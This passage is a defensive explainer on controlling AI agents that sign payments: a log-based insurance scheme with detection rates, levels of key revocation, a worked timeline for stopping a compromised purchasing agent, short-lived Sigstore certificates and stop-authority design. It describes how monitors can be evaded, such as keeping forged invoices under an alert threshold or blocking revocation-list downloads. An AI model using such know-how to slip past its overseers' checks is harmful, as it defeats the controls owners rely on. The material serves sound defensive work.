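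### Evidence for an insurance claim

A company that buys an agent from a vendor may depend on the vendor's logs when something goes wrong. Hua and colleagues designed an insurance scheme in which a missing log costs the vendor money. A vendor might promise, for example, that its agent will pay only merchants on an approved list, and at most $2,000 at a time.

1. **Promise.** The vendor writes the promise as a rule that code can check. It registers the rule's hash and a payout in a smart contract and pays a deposit into the contract. It can't change the promise afterwards.
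2. **Records.** Software in the agent's runtime records each tool call. After every record, it signs the number of records so far and a hash of them all, and sends both to the customer as a checkpoint. By default, it also puts a checkpoint on a blockchain after ten new records or 30 seconds, for customers who don't keep their own.
3. **Claim.** A customer who suspects a violation files a claim with a bond and the newest checkpoint.
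4. **Evidence.** The vendor has three days to send the full records to an independent examiner. If it sends nothing, or if the hashes don't match, the customer wins.
5. **Verdict.** The examiner runs the rule on the records. The contract then pays the customer or gives the bond to the vendor.

In tests on three benchmarks, the scheme caught a violation in 63.6% of the 709 runs that contained one. This rose to 79.8% when the agents recorded permissions as structured data. About 7% of the 298 clean runs set off a false alarm. In one false alarm, a user had asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife, and her address appeared in his message but not on the structured list of recipients.

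Results varied widely around the average. The scheme caught over 90% of successful attacks on AgentDojo, but at first fewer than 20% of the violations by customer-service agents, whose permissions were embedded in conversation. The AgentDojo result also looks better than a vendor could expect, because the researchers wrote some rules knowing what the attacks were. For example, one rule forbids messages containing the attack's exact phishing link. Rules about payees and amounts are easier to write in advance, so payments probably suit this scheme better than most tasks.

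Recording takes under 80 milliseconds per tool call and costs less than a cent per session. But the scheme assumes that the vendor installs the recording software correctly and that the agent can't alter it. It detects changes made to records after the customer has received a checkpoint, but not records that were false from the start. A vendor could also trigger violations in its own sessions and empty the deposit before real customers claim.

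### Four levels of revocation

Revocation can take away a single session or a relying party's trust in the key altogether.

| Level | What the owner does | What it stops | What can go on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Session | Cancels the agent's current login to the verifier | Requests in that session | The agent may open a new session |
| Permission | Removes the agent's right to use the key | All requests from that agent through the verifier | Other programs can still use the key |
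| Key | Disables the key in the HSM | All signing in that device | Anyone with a copy can still sign |
| Relying party's trust | Has the bank or the account contract reject the key | Acceptance of the key by that party | Other relying parties may still accept it |

Sessions should also end automatically. Sambrook and Sovio give their agents session tokens with a maximum number of signatures and an expiry time, which limits the harm a forgotten session can do.

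If an agent has been manipulated, removing its permission is usually enough, and it takes effect at the next request. If a thief may have copied the key, only the last level helps. An ordinary Ethereum account doesn't have that level, because the network accepts its original key for as long as the account exists. The owner has to move the money to a new account before the thief takes it. If the owner destroys their own key first, only a thief with a copy can move the money.

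### The 30 hours

The time it takes to stop an agent has three parts:

stopping time = time to detect + time to decide + time to propagate

The attack on the purchasing agent that lasted from 11 p.m. on Friday to 5 a.m. on Sunday could have gone like this.

- **Detection, 24 hours.** Once a day, at 11 p.m., a program compares the signed payments with the orders that staff have recorded. The attack begins just after Friday's comparison, so the program raises the alarm on Saturday night.
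- **Decision, 5 hours.** The employee on duty sees the alarm, but only the finance director may stop the agent, and she doesn't answer her phone until 4 a.m.
- **Propagation, 1 hour.** The company runs several copies of the verifier, which reload their rules once an hour. The last copy learns of the decision at 5 a.m.

Under the rolling cap, the attacker can take $20,000 in that time, and only faster detection would reduce that loss. Letting the employee on duty stop the agent at once would save almost five hours, but the attacker can already spend the second $10,000 by the time of the alarm.

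If the attacker sends forged invoices for $1,900 each, the first five total $9,500 and the verifier refuses the sixth. If the log triggers an alert for any refusal at the cap, the company would hear of the attack within minutes of its start. Even with the slow decision and the hourly reload, the agent would stop after just over six hours, and the loss would be at most $10,000. A careful attacker would avoid the alert by stopping at $9,500, so the company should also run the comparison with its orders more often, ideally before every signature.

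The company can also avoid the hour-long propagation delay by having every copy of the verifier check for a stop order before each signature.

### Relying parties that miss a revocation

A verifier under the owner's control can check for a stop order on every request, but a relying party may not. Some programs never check a list of revoked keys. A relying party that downloads the list once a day can keep accepting a revoked key for almost a day. Many programs also accept a certificate when they can't get the list, because rejecting it would cut off every user whenever the list server fails. An attacker who controls the network connection of such a program can keep a revoked key in use by blocking the download.

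Short-lived credentials let the owner revoke a key without notifying anyone who accepts it. Suppose the bank accepts the company's key only with a certificate that lasts an hour. To revoke the key, the company stops renewing the certificate, and within an hour the bank rejects the key. But the company has to renew the certificate at least 24 times a day, and if the server that issues it is down for more than an hour, payments stop.

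Sigstore, a free service for signing software, uses this approach. Its *Security model* says that Fulcio, the part that issues certificates, avoids the need for revocation by keeping them short-lived. Signing a release takes four steps:

1. The developer or agent logs in, and a program creates a temporary pair of keys.
2. Fulcio issues a certificate that links the public key to the login and, according to Sigstore, expires after ten minutes.
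3. The program signs the release and sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, a public log that records the time.
4. A user who installs the release a year later checks that the recorded time falls within those ten minutes.

The signing time has to come from Rekor or another trusted timestamping service, according to Sigstore. If the signer could supply it, someone who found an old temporary key could sign new software and backdate the signature.

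Short-lived certificates make the login more important than the key. An agent that can log in as the developer can get a new certificate at any time, so the owner has to cancel the login to stop it. The last certificate then works for at most ten minutes. The owner should also watch Rekor for releases that nobody planned.

### Signatures already released

Revoking a key doesn't recall anything it has signed. A malicious release that an agent signed through Sigstore on Monday still passes signature verification after the owner cancels the login on Tuesday, because the certificate was valid when the agent signed. The publisher has to ship a newer version or have updaters block the bad one by its hash.

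A bank can be stricter and reject any payment that arrives after the revocation, whatever date the payment carries. This also stops payments that an attacker obtained earlier and held back. A smart-contract account does the same if the owner removes a session key, because the contract checks the key when the payment arrives. A relying party that checks only the date inside the payment lacks this protection, because a thief with the key can write any date.

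Held-back transactions from an ordinary Ethereum account are harder to stop. Suppose the agent has signed transactions with serial numbers 41, 42 and 43, but only number 41 has reached the network. The owner can invalidate the other two by signing harmless transactions with the same numbers, provided these go through before the attacker submits the originals. This again requires the key, so the owner should destroy it last. The owner has to cancel any token permits and approvals separately.

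The owner has to know about these signatures to cancel them. With a complete log, the owner can find every signature that the agent obtained since the attack began and that hasn't yet expired or been used. A witnessed log also helps to separate good signatures from bad ones. Relying parties had to reject DigiNotar's genuine certificates along with the false ones because nobody could tell them apart. If outside witnesses had signed a log of the certificates before the break-in, relying parties could have kept accepting the ones in it.

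### Who may stop the agent

The login used to stop an agent should not have permission to sign anything or restart the agent. Someone who steals it could then interrupt payments but not take money. The agent should have no control over this login, and the people who hold it must be able to use it without relying on any system the agent runs. For example, if the agent manages the company's chat server, the emergency phone number should be kept on paper.

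An owner can also prepare for the loss of a key by signing a message in advance that instructs relying parties to reject the key, and keeping the message offline. OpenPGP, a standard for signing and encrypting email, has long supported this. The message works even if a thief has deleted the key, and anyone who finds the message can only use it to revoke the key early.

The more easily a company can undo a mistaken stop, the more people it can allow to stop an agent. Suppose an automatic monitor checks 40 payments a day and wrongly raises the alarm for one in a thousand, which makes about 15 false alarms a year. If the company expects one real attack in ten years, it will see around 150 false alarms for each real one. If each alarm pauses the agent for two hours, false alarms will pause it for about 30 hours a year, which the company can probably accept. If each alarm instead made the bank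 reject the key, and registering a new one took two days, the company would be unable to make payments for about a month each year. A monitor or any employee can therefore be allowed to pause the agent, but revoking the key should take two people.

### Rehearsal

The company can't know its stopping time until it has tried to stop the agent. In a rehearsal, someone submits a harmless but suspicious request without telling the staff on duty. The request could be an invoice for goods nobody ordered, sent from a test supplier that the company controls. The company measures how long the alarm, the decision and the propagation each take. At least one rehearsal should fall on a weekend.

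The company should test separately whether relying parties honor a revocation. It registers a spare key with the bank, revokes it, and then uses it to sign a one-dollar payment to another of its own accounts. If the bank still pays the dollar the next day, the revocation hasn't worked. The company should repeat the test with every other relying party. It should also check that it can register a replacement key and resume payments, because staff who fear that they won't be able to restart the agent will hesitate to stop it.
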